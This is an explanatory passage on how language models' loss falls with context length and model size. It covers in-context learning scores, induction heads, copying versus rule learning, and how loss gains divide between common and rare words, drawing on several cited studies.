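In both models, loss falls by 0.40 nats between tokens 50 and 500, so their in-context learning scores are equal. However, curves fitted to their losses have exponents of 0.3 and 0.5. Both measurements are correct, but the scores alone would suggest that size makes no difference to the use of context, while the exponents would suggest that the large model uses context much better.

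From token 500 to token 5,000, the small model's loss falls by 0.20 nats and the large model's by only 0.13. The large model has the higher exponent but now benefits less from added text, because its loss fell faster at first and has less left to fall. With these curves, the large model's loss falls faster until about token 133, where the gap between the two models is widest, at 0.54 nats. After that, the small model's loss falls faster.

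The invented pair also matches the finer details of Olsson's result. More than half of the gap at token 50 has formed by token 10, and later in the sequence the small model catches up slightly. So the findings of a constant score and a rising exponent can both be correct.

Other pairs of curves with equal scores behave differently from this one. For example, 2.5 + 2.592/T^0.3 and 2.0 + 2.592/T^0.3 have the same exponent and equal scores, but the gap between them stays at 0.50 nats however long the context becomes. The loss at two positions cannot distinguish these cases, so one needs measurements at several positions, including some well beyond 500.

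### Differences, ratios and exponents

The disagreement is therefore partly about how to measure a model's use of context. The common measures give these results for the two invented models.

| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from token 50 to 500 | 0.40 nats | 0.40 nats |
| That drop as a share of the loss at token 50 | 12% | 14% |
| Share of the distance to the model's own floor covered by that drop | 50% | 68% |
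| Fitted exponent | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Drop from token 500 to 5,000 | 0.20 nats | 0.13 nats |

A difference in nats is the right measure of how much the added text improves predictions, because equal differences multiply the probability of the correct token by equal factors. Between tokens 50 and 500, the small model's geometric mean probability rises from 3.7% to 5.5% and the large model's from 6.2% to 9.2%, an increase of 49% in each case. Differences can also be summed along a text, contribute directly to the average loss, and can be calculated without estimating a floor.

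A ratio of losses shows what proportion of the starting loss the added text removed. For the same drop, this proportion is higher for a larger model because its starting loss is lower. The ratio is one way to express Olsson and colleagues' remark that a large model's lower starting loss probably makes the same drop harder to achieve. They thought this made the constant score strange rather than shocking.

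But the ratio uses zero loss as its baseline, which no model can reach on human text. Suppose someone mixed unpredictable material, such as serial numbers, evenly through the test text, adding 1 nat to both models' average loss at every position. The drops would still be 0.40 nats, but as shares of the starting loss they would fall from 12% and 14% to 9% and 11%, although neither model had become worse at using context.

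How hard a drop in loss is to achieve depends on how much the additional context helps predict the text. An ideal predictor's loss would also fall between tokens 50 and 500. If it fell by 0.40 nats, both models would have matched that drop, and the constant score would reflect the text rather than the models. If it fell by 0.80 nats, both would have missed half of the possible gain. Nobody knows the ideal predictor's loss at either position, so the remark about difficulty is plausible but untested.

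An exponent describes how quickly a model approaches its own floor as the context grows, not how low that floor is or how many nats remain to be gained. A model that made almost no use of distant text would reach its floor early and could have a high exponent. For instance, the curve 3.0 + 3/T has an exponent of 1, twice that of the large model above, but it drops by only 0.05 nats between tokens 50 and 500 and levels off at a much higher loss.

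Predicting the benefit of a longer window from a fit like Xiong and colleagues' requires both α and β. The expected gain from doubling the context is the current distance above the floor, γ, multiplied by 1 − 2^−β. A higher β increases that fraction, but at long contexts it has usually also shrunk the distance. At token 500, the small invented model is 0.40 nats above its floor, and doubling the context lowers its loss by 19% of that distance, or 0.075 nats. The large invented model is only 0.19 nats above its floor, so although it gains 29% of the distance, its loss falls by 0.054 nats.

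Such results are clearest when a paper gives the loss at several positions for each model size, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. An exponent alone doesn't show which model gains more from the next thousand tokens.

### What truncating the context adds

All the evidence from Olsson's and Kaplan's groups comes from position averaging. Cífka and Liutkus used context truncation, which holds the target words fixed, to compare GPT-2 (117 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and GPT-J (6.1 billion). All three models divide text into tokens the same way. The test text included fiction, an online manual and debates from the European Parliament.

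Larger models had lower losses, and the improvement came mostly from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. Very long contexts added little, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues' finding that extra size brings little further advantage after the first few hundred tokens. However, they found that more than half of the gap between smaller and larger models appeared within the first ten tokens, which is earlier than the main gain here.

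The discrepancy has several possible causes. Holding the target words fixed could change the curve, and so could starting the context mid-sentence, which gives a model less information than a document's opening words would. The models are also less suited to studying size, because GPT-J has a different developer, design and training collection from the two GPT-2 models, so part of its lead may come from the data. With only eight documents, a few long passages could also move the range. Olsson's models are better evidence for exactly where the gap opens, because they shared their training text. The two studies agree on whether the gap keeps widening over long contexts.

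Cífka and Liutkus also measured how much the predictions change as the context grows, whether or not they improve. They took each model's probabilities for the next token given 1,023 tokens of context as the reference, and calculated their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the probabilities given a shorter context. This is the average extra loss from using the short-context probabilities if the full-context ones were correct. They treated the change in divergence from adding one more token to the context as that token's importance, then scaled the sizes of these changes to add up to 1 for each predicted word.

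Importance fell with distance roughly as a power law, and distant tokens had a smaller share of the total importance in the larger models. Cífka and Liutkus suggest that extra capacity may let a model rely more on nearby text. That fits the early gap, but the distant share can also fall when distant text affects predictions as much as before. For example, if nearby tokens change a small model's predictions by 1.0 nat and distant ones change them by 0.2, the distant share is 17%. If nearby tokens change a large model's predictions by 1.5 nats and distant ones still change them by 0.2, the distant share is 12%.

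They also found that, among the tokens in the context, proper nouns had the most influence on later predictions, and that this was less pronounced in the smallest model. The result fits two explanations. Larger models may have greater knowledge, having memorised more about the people and places named, so that they can infer from a name what the document is about. Or they may use context better, by copying a name more reliably when it comes up again.

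### Repeat measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have confirmed parts of Olsson and colleagues' result and complicated others. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, calculated the score for Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and for small models of their own. To reduce noise, they averaged the loss over tokens 40 to 60 and over tokens 450 to 550. In the Pythia models, the score rose most steeply between 1 and 2 billion training tokens, somewhat earlier than in Olsson's models but just as abruptly.

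In their own two-layer model, the score pulled away from that of a one-layer model between 32 and 64 million tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the timing depends on the number of training steps as well as the number of tokens, so the jump comes after fewer tokens when the batch is smaller. If two models were trained with different batch sizes, one could have made the jump by one billion tokens while the other had not, and their scores would differ for reasons unrelated to parameter count. The three Pythia models used the same batch size and are good evidence for the jump. They are weak evidence that the score's level is constant across sizes, because they differ only about sixfold in size and the study followed them for just the first 10 billion tokens.

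The study of looped models used similar averages, over tokens 40 to 60 and 490 to 510. In its models of about 3 billion parameters, the score rose early in training and then declined, because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones. The looped model and the one built by copying layers finished with higher scores than the standard model, though all three were trained on the same text. The score therefore depends on the amount of training and the architecture, and 0.4 nats is not a universal value.

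The study also includes models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, but comparing the three sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size on the score, because each was trained on a different number of tokens. The largest model also has a different training mixture and context window, and because its tokenizer is different, its 500th token comes after a different amount of text than the smaller models' does.

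The decline during training does resemble the effect of size in one respect, because in both cases the early part of the window improves sooner or more than the rest. A model that trains for longer on new text presumably acquires more knowledge, so the resemblance gives some support to Olsson's explanation. It could equally mean that late positions, which have more context, were already closer to the lowest achievable loss.

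Larger models' better use of context may not be a single ability. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour tokens that have appeared in its context, whether or not they are relevant. They tested Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters and Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion. The largest models were four times as resistant as the smallest to false claims in the context, but twice as likely to copy arbitrary tokens from it.

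Both trends followed power laws in model size, in opposite directions, and appeared in both families. Kukreja and colleagues infer that filtering context by meaning and copying from it mechanically are separate behaviours. In ordinary text, copying lowers the loss when a name or phrase is repeated and raises it when something else follows, while filtering helps when earlier statements are misleading. The per-position loss combines these effects, so models of two sizes could show the same drop between tokens 50 and 500 while using the intervening text differently.

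## Whether the drop in loss along the sequence measures learning from context

The roughly constant in-context learning score suggests a simple argument about model size:

1. A model's loss falls as it reads further into a text.
2. The size of the fall shows how much the model learns from context.
3. The fall is about the same in small and large models.
4. So larger models do not learn more from context.

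The measurements support the claims that loss falls along the sequence and that it falls by about the same amount at every model size. The weak point is the assumption that this fall measures learning from context. Olsson and colleagues define in-context learning as the fall in loss, which makes the assumption true by definition. They note that many researchers use the term more narrowly, to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The argument fails if "learning from context" means a fall in loss when it appears in the premises but few-shot learning when it appears in the conclusion.

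### Four ways later tokens become easier

The simplest way for a model to use earlier text is to copy from it, since a name, phrase or line of code that has appeared once often appears again. Earlier text also settles the topic and style. After a page of a contract, legal terms become more likely and slang less so. Earlier text can also help a model recall facts from training. Once a passage is clearly about Marie Curie, a model that has learned about her can predict "polonium" even if the word hasn't appeared yet. Finally, a model can infer a task. After a list that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, it can infer that a capital city should follow "Egypt".

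Only the last of these is few-shot learning, but the score adds all four together. In the invented example below, a small and a large model have the same score for different reasons.

| Source of the drop from token 50 to 500 | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.28 nats | 0.22 nats |
| Topic and style | 0.08 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Recalling stored facts | 0.03 nats | 0.10 nats |
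| Inferring a task | 0.01 nats | 0.03 nats |
| Total | 0.40 nats | 0.40 nats |

Real contributions would overlap, so nobody could divide them this neatly.

Few-shot learning could also improve a lot without changing the score much, because ordinary text contains few lists of worked examples. If one token in a thousand near position 500 is an answer in such a list, and a larger model's loss on those tokens is 3 nats lower, this lowers its average loss there by only 0.003 nats. The score also leaves out anything a model learns before token 50. Five pairs of countries and capitals take about 20 to 30 tokens, so a model could already have inferred the task by then.

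### How induction heads copy

Researchers know most about the copying part. Olsson and colleagues traced it to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. Treating "Dursley" as one token, the process has three steps:

1. In an early layer, another head, the previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
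2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Mrs", with these records and finds the match at "Dursley".
3. The head copies "Dursley" from that position towards the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

This takes at least two layers, because the records must exist before the induction head can search them. That would explain why the score never rose much in the one-layer model.

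To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so a head that raises the probability of the right token on the second pass must be using the first. These heads appeared during the same early stretch of training in which the score jumped, and more than 75% of the final score formed then. On the opening of a *Harry Potter* book, the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

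The timing alone can't show that the heads cause the jump in score, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to let a head use information about the previous token within a single layer. One-layer models then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

They also switched off individual heads in small models. In models built only from attention layers, almost all of the score came from induction heads, and switching off most of the other heads raised it. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or by copying, so copying contributes more when the model's ability to use general knowledge is damaged. A model can therefore get a higher score by becoming worse at predicting text from what it already knows.

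They did not run this test on their six main models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. In their rating, the evidence that induction heads produce most of the score is strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each large model, and other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers could have formed at the same time as induction heads.

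*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a hint that larger models have alternatives to induction heads. It tested models on artificial token sequences with these heads switched off. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance.

Induction heads can also do more than repeat exact tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that matched words across English, French and German, and another that picked out earlier lines with the same pattern as the current one. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate group of heads that copy whole words or concepts. When the researchers switched off the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated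 word for word. So even if the score depends on induction heads, it could partly reflect more abstract uses of context.

### The score and few-shot accuracy depend on different heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured both the score and few-shot accuracy in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2. In each model, they compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs contain a compact representation of the task in the prompt.

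To find function vector heads, researchers gave a model examples with the answers shuffled, which made the task unclear. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If the right answer became more probable, that head carried information about the task.

Next they disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by fixing each one's output at its average value. They measured the score on 10,000 pieces of text and few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Some heads are both induction heads and function vector heads, so in the main comparison, when they disabled one kind, they left the top 2% of the other kind alone.

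In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads hurt it much more, and the difference grew with model size. The score, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although this difference shrank as models grew.

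Changing the heads that matter for few-shot learning can therefore barely change the score. This is good evidence against using the score as a substitute for few-shot accuracy, but it applies only to fully trained models. Forming induction heads could still be a necessary stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and that few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared.

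### Training a model to copy less

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether few-shot learning needs that stage. Their method, HAPAX, removes much of the reward for copying by leaving a token out of the training loss if it and the token before it have already appeared together in the window. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss, though the model still received them as input.

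They trained a HAPAX model and an ordinary one, each with a billion parameters, using Pythia's settings. HAPAX lowered accuracy at repeating random sequences by 66% relative to the ordinary model. To check whether this drop came only from counting fewer tokens, they trained a third model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

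They then compared the two main models on 34 few-shot tasks, such as naming capitals and translating words, in which the model must produce an answer rather than find it in the question. Each prompt had five examples. Sometimes an example happened to have the same answer as the test question, so the researchers repeated the test without those cases.

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary model's mean accuracy | HAPAX model's mean accuracy | Tasks where ordinary was significantly better | Tasks where HAPAX was significantly better |
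|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as usual | 20.6% | 19.5% | 9 | 13 |
| Right answer kept out | 15.1% | 22.1% | 2 | 26 |

HAPAX did better on more tasks in the first row but had a slightly lower mean, largely because of three tasks about whole sentences. On those tasks, the ordinary model averaged 39.2% and HAPAX 9.4%. When the examples didn't include the right answer, the ordinary model fell to 4.7% and HAPAX rose to 18.1%. Much of the ordinary model's success on these tasks apparently came from repeating answers it had just seen.

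The score improved sharply early in the ordinary model's training, as in Olsson's experiments, but got worse during HAPAX training. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated it using only text in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The ordinary model's sharp improvement disappeared, and the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable. Most of that improvement therefore comes from copying, at least in models of this size.

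This suggests a reason for the constant score. Repeats become more common as a text goes on. Suppose a model could copy 15% of tokens at position 50 and 30% at position 500, and that copying lowered the loss on each by 2.5 nats. In any model that had learned to copy, copying alone would make the average loss about 0.38 nats lower at position 500 than at position 50. A larger model would probably gain somewhat less from each copied token, because it would predict some of them well without copying, so other gains would have to make up the difference to keep the score constant.

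The experiment shows that few-shot learning can develop without the sudden jump and with much less copying. Induction heads may still be necessary, because the HAPAX model still had one strong matching head, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Accuracy was also low on many tasks. Şahin and colleagues got similar results with two more random seeds and with 2.8-billion-parameter models, but these sizes cover too narrow a range to show how few-shot learning changes with size.

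### Copying and rule learning at different sizes

*ICLEval* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters on 12 tasks meant to need little outside knowledge. Two of the tasks test exact copying. In one, a model completes a random string that appeared earlier in a passage. In the other, it looks up a random key in a list and returns the text stored under it. The other ten require a model to infer a rule from examples, such as how to reorder four words or which numbers to keep from a list.

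The Llama 2 models allow a comparison within one family. Each score is the average share of correct answers across tasks of one kind.

| Task | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a passage | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Copying from a list of keys | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Format rules | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Order rules | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Counting, filtering and relations | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
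| Rules for lists of numbers | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Copying did not improve with size, but rule learning did. The smallest model tested, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, also scored 0.89 on copying from a passage. So many models got this score that the remaining items may have been hard for some other reason, which would hide any advantage of size. Chen and colleagues found that the tokenizer had a large effect on this task. Llama 3, which has a different tokenizer, scored only 0.64 with 70 billion parameters. Copying from a list is more informative because the Llama 2 scores are far from perfect, and they still show no trend with size.

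The abilities also developed at different times. TinyLlama reached its best score for copying from a passage within 10 billion training tokens, while its rule learning was still improving slowly after 200 billion. The drop in loss along the sequence grew sharply early in training and then stayed level for a long time, which resembles the development of copying much more than that of rule learning.

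### When the context conflicts with stored facts

Kukreja and colleagues found that larger models resist false claims better but copy arbitrary words more. They measured both effects as changes in a word's logit, the raw number that a model converts into a probability. Each prompt contained one of four kinds of context, followed by a request for a fact, such as the capital of Germany. The table shows how much the misleading word's logit increased on average in the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models.

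| Context before the question | Example of a misleading word | 111 million | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about the answer | Munich, as the capital of Germany | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| True statement about a related fact | Paris, as the capital of France | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| True but irrelevant statement | "mammals", in a sentence about dolphins | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random word | "Telescope" | 0.82 | 1.97 |

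The larger of these models were also trained on more text, because the amount was chosen to suit each model's size. The Pythia models, which were all trained on the same amount, showed the same four trends.

The effect on the answer was largest for false statements. After a statement such as that Munich is the capital, the smallest model gave the false answer a logit 5.53 higher than the true one, making it about 250 times as probable. The largest model favoured the true answer by 1.03, or a factor of about 2.8. Despite the stronger pull of random words, putting one in front of the question left the true answer well ahead, by 8.24 in the largest model and 5.54 in the smallest.

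Whether the large model made better use of context here depends on the text. Continuing to predict Berlin lowers the loss in an encyclopedia article with one mistake, but raises it in a novel where Munich is the capital. The false statement changed the large model's prediction less, so by a literal definition the model learned less from it.

### Removing weights from a model

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed a growing share of the weights from two OPT and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, without retraining them. They recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

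| Task | Weights removed within the 5% limit |
|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 30% to 40% |
| Answering with the evidence in the prompt | 50% to 60% |
| Giving a made-up answer stated in the prompt | 70% |
| Learning a classification rule from 32 examples | 60% to 70% |

As weights were removed, models lost the ability to recall facts well before they lost the ability to use context. Removing weights damages a trained model, which isn't the same as training a smaller one, so Jin and colleagues also compared separately trained OPT models that had read the same amount of text. On questions answered from memory, the model with 13 billion parameters lost more than 5% of the accuracy of the one with 30 billion. When the prompt contained the evidence, even a model with 6.7 billion parameters lost no more than 5%.

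Removing weights improved some models. One OPT model became 9.7% more accurate at giving the made-up answer, perhaps because its weaker memories interfered less with its use of the prompt. This would fit Kukreja's finding that smaller models are more easily influenced by false statements.

The results on classification rules seem to conflict with ICLEval, where larger models were clearly better at learning rules, but the tasks differ a good deal. Jin's tasks involved sorting sets of four numbers into two or four classes, so a guess would often be right. If accuracy on a two-class task fell from 80% to 76%, the model would stay within the 5% limit but lose 13% of its advantage over guessing. ICLEval mostly required an exact output, often several words or numbers long, which leaves more room for larger models to do better. Models may need few parameters to learn simple rules but many more to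 learn complicated ones.

### What remains of the argument

In Olsson's models, the text between tokens 50 and 500 lowered the loss by about the same number of nats at every model size. Copying probably explains much of this, because models learn to copy early and small models already do it well. The evidence for this explanation is strongest for models with up to a few billion parameters.

Larger models may still be better at few-shot learning, which the score mostly does not measure. ICLEval found clear gains with size on the harder rules. But the claim that larger models learn more from context is too broad, because small models copy about as accurately, use evidence in the prompt nearly as well, and follow false statements more readily. A better test would calculate the score for many model sizes using only tokens that copying cannot predict. If larger models then scored higher, copying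 would have been obscuring a real difference in how they use context.

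## Which words and which errors account for the gain

Researchers can sort test tokens into groups and calculate each model's loss on each group. Scoring models only on tokens that copying cannot predict is one example. Researchers usually group tokens by how common the word is. One study found that larger models improve most on rare words, and another found that they improve mainly on common ones, but the two studies measured different things and their results are mostly compatible. Other researchers have split the loss by the kind of error a model makes.

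### How an average splits into groups

If every token belongs to exactly one group, the average loss is

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

where w is a group's share of the tokens and L with a subscript is its mean loss. Two models tested on the same text have the same shares, so the size gap splits in the same way. Each group contributes its share of the tokens times its own gap. The losses below are invented.

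| Group | Share of tokens | Small model | Large model | Gap per token | Contribution to the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 75% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Less common words | 24% | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Very rare words | 1% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| All | 100% | 2.67 | 2.38 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The large model's predictions improve ten times as much per token on very rare words as on common ones, but very rare words supply only 7% of the total gain. The improvement per token is smallest on common words, yet they supply about half of the gain because they occur far more often. Whether the large model's advantage appears greatest on rare or common words therefore depends on whether we measure gain per token or total gain.

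A group's share of a model's total loss is another, separate quantity. Common words account for 56% of the small model's loss and 57% of the large model's. These shares show where each model's remaining loss is. Finding where the loss fell between the two models requires multiplying each share by that model's overall loss and comparing the results.

### The lead on rare words

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, compared 25 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families, ranging from 70 million to 66 billion parameters. They wanted to explain why larger models are worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so they tested the models on text from four reading experiments. The text consists of about 121,000 words from short stories, newspaper editorials, a novel and brief passages.

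They measured each word's surprisal, which is its loss in bits, adding up the tokens if the tokenizer had split the word. They then estimated each word's frequency from about 33 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training data, and sorted the words people had read into five equal groups by frequency.

The difference between small and large models was biggest for the rarest group of words and much smaller for the others. People slow down on rare words, but the larger models predict those words too well to match that slowdown.

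Part of the pattern may come from counting by word, because a rare word often consists of several tokens and a model's small advantage on each token adds up over the whole word. Memorisation could also contribute, since the novel, Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, is free online and larger models may remember more of it. But the same pattern appeared in all four sets of text.

Larger models take time to develop their lead on rare words. Oh and colleagues also tested Pythia models at nine points in training. Over the first 256 steps, models of every size mainly learned to predict common words, and there was no strong trend with size up to step 1,000. From step 2,000, after about 4 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, the larger models began to pull ahead as the smaller ones improved more slowly. By the end of training, the gap was smallest for the most common group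 of words and grew steadily toward the rarest. Comparing model sizes very early in training would therefore miss most of the effect.

One experiment tested how larger models predict rare words by cutting the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens and measuring surprisal again, using only the rarest group of words and the eight fully trained Pythia models. Every model got worse as the context shrank, and the larger models got worse by more, so they must have been getting more from the removed text. The larger models still predicted better than the smaller ones with only nine tokens, which agrees with the finding that most of the gap between them appears within the first ten tokens of the window.

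The extra benefit from distant text can be consistent with Olsson and colleagues' result that loss falls by about the same amount between tokens 50 and 500 at every size, because their average covers all tokens and this test covers only rare words. If a larger model gained 0.2 nats more than a small one from distant text on a fifth of the tokens, and 0.05 nats less on the rest, the two models' average gains would be equal. Nobody has run the truncation test on the common words to check this.

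### The claim for common words

Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that enlarging the tokenizer's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens lowered a small model's overall loss by about 0.04 nats. Its loss fell by about 0.1 on the 2,500 most common words but rose by more than 2 on the 20,000 rarest. To see whether adding parameters has the same effect, Kim tested three Pythia models on Paloma, a varied collection of text for evaluating language models.

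The first three columns of figures below are Kim's, with the losses in nats. The last two are the overall loss multiplied by each group's share of it.

| Model | Loss on common words | Overall loss | Common words' share of total loss | Part from common words | Part from other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 4.48 | 4.32 | about 48% | 2.07 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 3.76 | 2.51 | about 70% | 1.76 | 0.75 |
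| 6.9 billion | 3.38 | 2.26 | about 70% | 1.58 | 0.68 |

Kim concludes that larger models, like larger vocabularies, improve mainly on common words, but that larger models do so without getting worse on rare ones. The table supports the main role of common words only between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, where overall loss falls by 0.25 nats and common words account for about 70% of the drop. That percentage is rough, and could be anywhere from about 50% to 90% if each share of total loss were off by one percentage point. Between 160 million and 1 billion parameters, overall loss falls by 1.81 nats, and tokens other than common words account for 1.49 of that, or more than 80%.

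The 1-billion-parameter model's figure for common words, 3.76 nats, also seems too high to be its average loss over every occurrence of those words. Kim found that the 2,500 words make up about three quarters of the running text in two large web collections. If that share held for Paloma, an average of 3.76 nats would mean that these words contribute 0.75 × 3.76, or 2.82 nats, which is more than the model's overall loss of 2.51.

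The most likely explanation for this is that Kim averaged over the 2,500 distinct words, counting each once. "The" would then have no more influence than the 2,500th word on the list, although it occurs far more often and is usually easier to predict. The figures would also fit if the words made up only about 47% of the tokens in Paloma. A mix-up of units would not explain it, because Kim's formulas use natural logarithms throughout, and nearly all of the common words are single tokens, so counting words instead of tokens makes little difference.

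### An unusual model

The first step in the table is suspiciously large. A sixfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 1.81 nats, and a further sevenfold increase lowers it by only 0.25. If the other tokens are a quarter of the text, the 160-million-parameter model's loss on them averages 9 nats, not far below the 10.8 nats it would get by guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens.

Separate measurements suggest that the problem is in this model. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested several Pythia runs of each size on web pages from August 2026. They report loss per byte. Converted at their sample's average of about 4.7 bytes per Pythia token, the losses are approximately 3.5 nats per token at 70 million parameters, 3.1 at 160 million and 2.8 at 410 million, with no jump. The same conversion gives 2.3 nats for a pair of 6.9-billion-parameter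 models, close to Kim's 2.26, so the two sets of text seem about equally hard. Kim's 4.32 is more than a nat higher than expected.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left the standard public release of the 160-million-parameter model out of their averages because its loss was too far above that of the other runs of that size. If Kim used that release, the first step mostly reflects one bad run and is poor evidence about either common or rare words.

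The step from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters is more trustworthy, and Kim's results for OLMo-2, a newer open model family, are similar. Between 1 and 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2's overall loss fell from 2.35 to 2.12 nats, and the share of that loss from common words rose from 71% to 72.5%. Common words therefore accounted for about 57% of the gain.

### How far the two studies disagree

Oh's and Kim's studies divide the text differently. If 2,500 words cover three quarters of running text, they fill most of the four groups of more common words in Oh's study, and the rarest group consists almost entirely of other words. Suppose the loss gap between small and large models is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50 nats from the most common fifth of the text to the rarest. The rarest fifth then has by far the largest gap, as Oh and colleagues found, but the other four supply 58% of the total gain, about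 what Kim's OLMo-2 figures imply for common words.

If common words make up three quarters of the test text, they supply most of the gain because there are so many of them. They would supply 75% of it if every token improved equally. By Kim's figures, they supply about 57% for OLMo-2 and 70% for Pythia, so they would be improving somewhat less per occurrence than other words. However, if they are only 47% of the tokens in Paloma, they improve more per occurrence than other words. The comparison doesn't include the common words' share of the tokens in the test text, which is needed to decide between these two readings.

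A second set of Kim's results looks more like a contradiction. Kim compares the 2,500 most frequent words with the 10,000 least frequent in a list of 333,333 words counted in about a trillion words of web text.

| Models | Fall in loss on the top 2,500 | Fall in loss on the bottom 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion | 0.46 nats | 0.06 nats |
| OLMo-2, 1 to 7 billion | 0.40 nats | 0.08 nats |

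Here predictions of rare words hardly improve. But the list stops at words that occur once in 100 million. The bottom 10,000 together make up roughly 0.01% of running text, so few of them would appear in a test set and their average is probably noisy. The words between the top and bottom groups appear in neither column, though they make up about a quarter of the text and fill Oh's rarest group.

Oh's result holds for words that are uncommon but still appear in ordinary books and newspapers, and evidence from four families of models supports it. Larger models may well gain little on words that almost never appear. Kim's broader claim, that larger models lower the loss mainly through common words, is plausible above a billion parameters, but mostly because common words make up most of the text.

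### Comparing models of different sizes at equal loss

Both studies compare finished models, and the larger model always has the lower loss. A larger model might do better on rare words because size helps particularly with those words, or because any model that reaches a lower loss has to get better at them. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing models of different sizes at points in training where their overall losses are equal.

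In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed about 100,000 individual tokens from 50 books through the saved checkpoints of six OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six models used the same tokenizer and trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The researchers fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity over the rest of training and sorted the tokens into those still improving, getting worse or no longer changing. About 60% of the tokens fell into one of these groups.

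The models' curves for a given group of tokens differed when plotted against training compute but largely coincided when plotted against overall perplexity. When a small model late in training and a large model early in training had the same average loss, they also had about the same loss on each of these groups. The pattern of improvement thus seems to depend mostly on how far the average loss has fallen.

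The order of learning was similar too. Tokens whose loss had stopped changing in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training had also stopped changing in the larger models. These were mainly prepositions, determiners, punctuation and the later pieces of words. Smaller models were often still improving on tokens where the 175-billion-parameter model had stopped. This fits Oh's finding that every model learns common words first. It doesn't conflict with Kim's finding, because a list of 2,500 words includes many ordinary nouns and verbs as well as the words that models learn earliest.

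The one exception was the group of tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model predicted worse and worse after the first tenth of its training. On these tokens, the larger models first got worse and then recovered. Selection may explain part of this difference, because choosing tokens on which one model got worse guarantees that its own loss on them will rise.

The comparison can only cover losses that both models reach, so it leaves out the last part of the largest model's training. It also uses early checkpoints of the large model, from before most of its learning-rate decay. Even when two models have the same average loss on a group of tokens, they can make their mistakes on different tokens within it.

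Xia and colleagues found text on which models with equal loss behave differently only by constructing it. They first tried film subtitles with some or all of the tokens replaced by random ones, and then wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Larger models had lower perplexity on both. They then generated text by subtracting the probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter model from those of a 125-million-parameter one at each step, which favours words to which only the small model gives a high probability. The results were mostly grammatical but made little sense. For example, one passage begins with the claim that it was fortunate the day "wasn't all that great".

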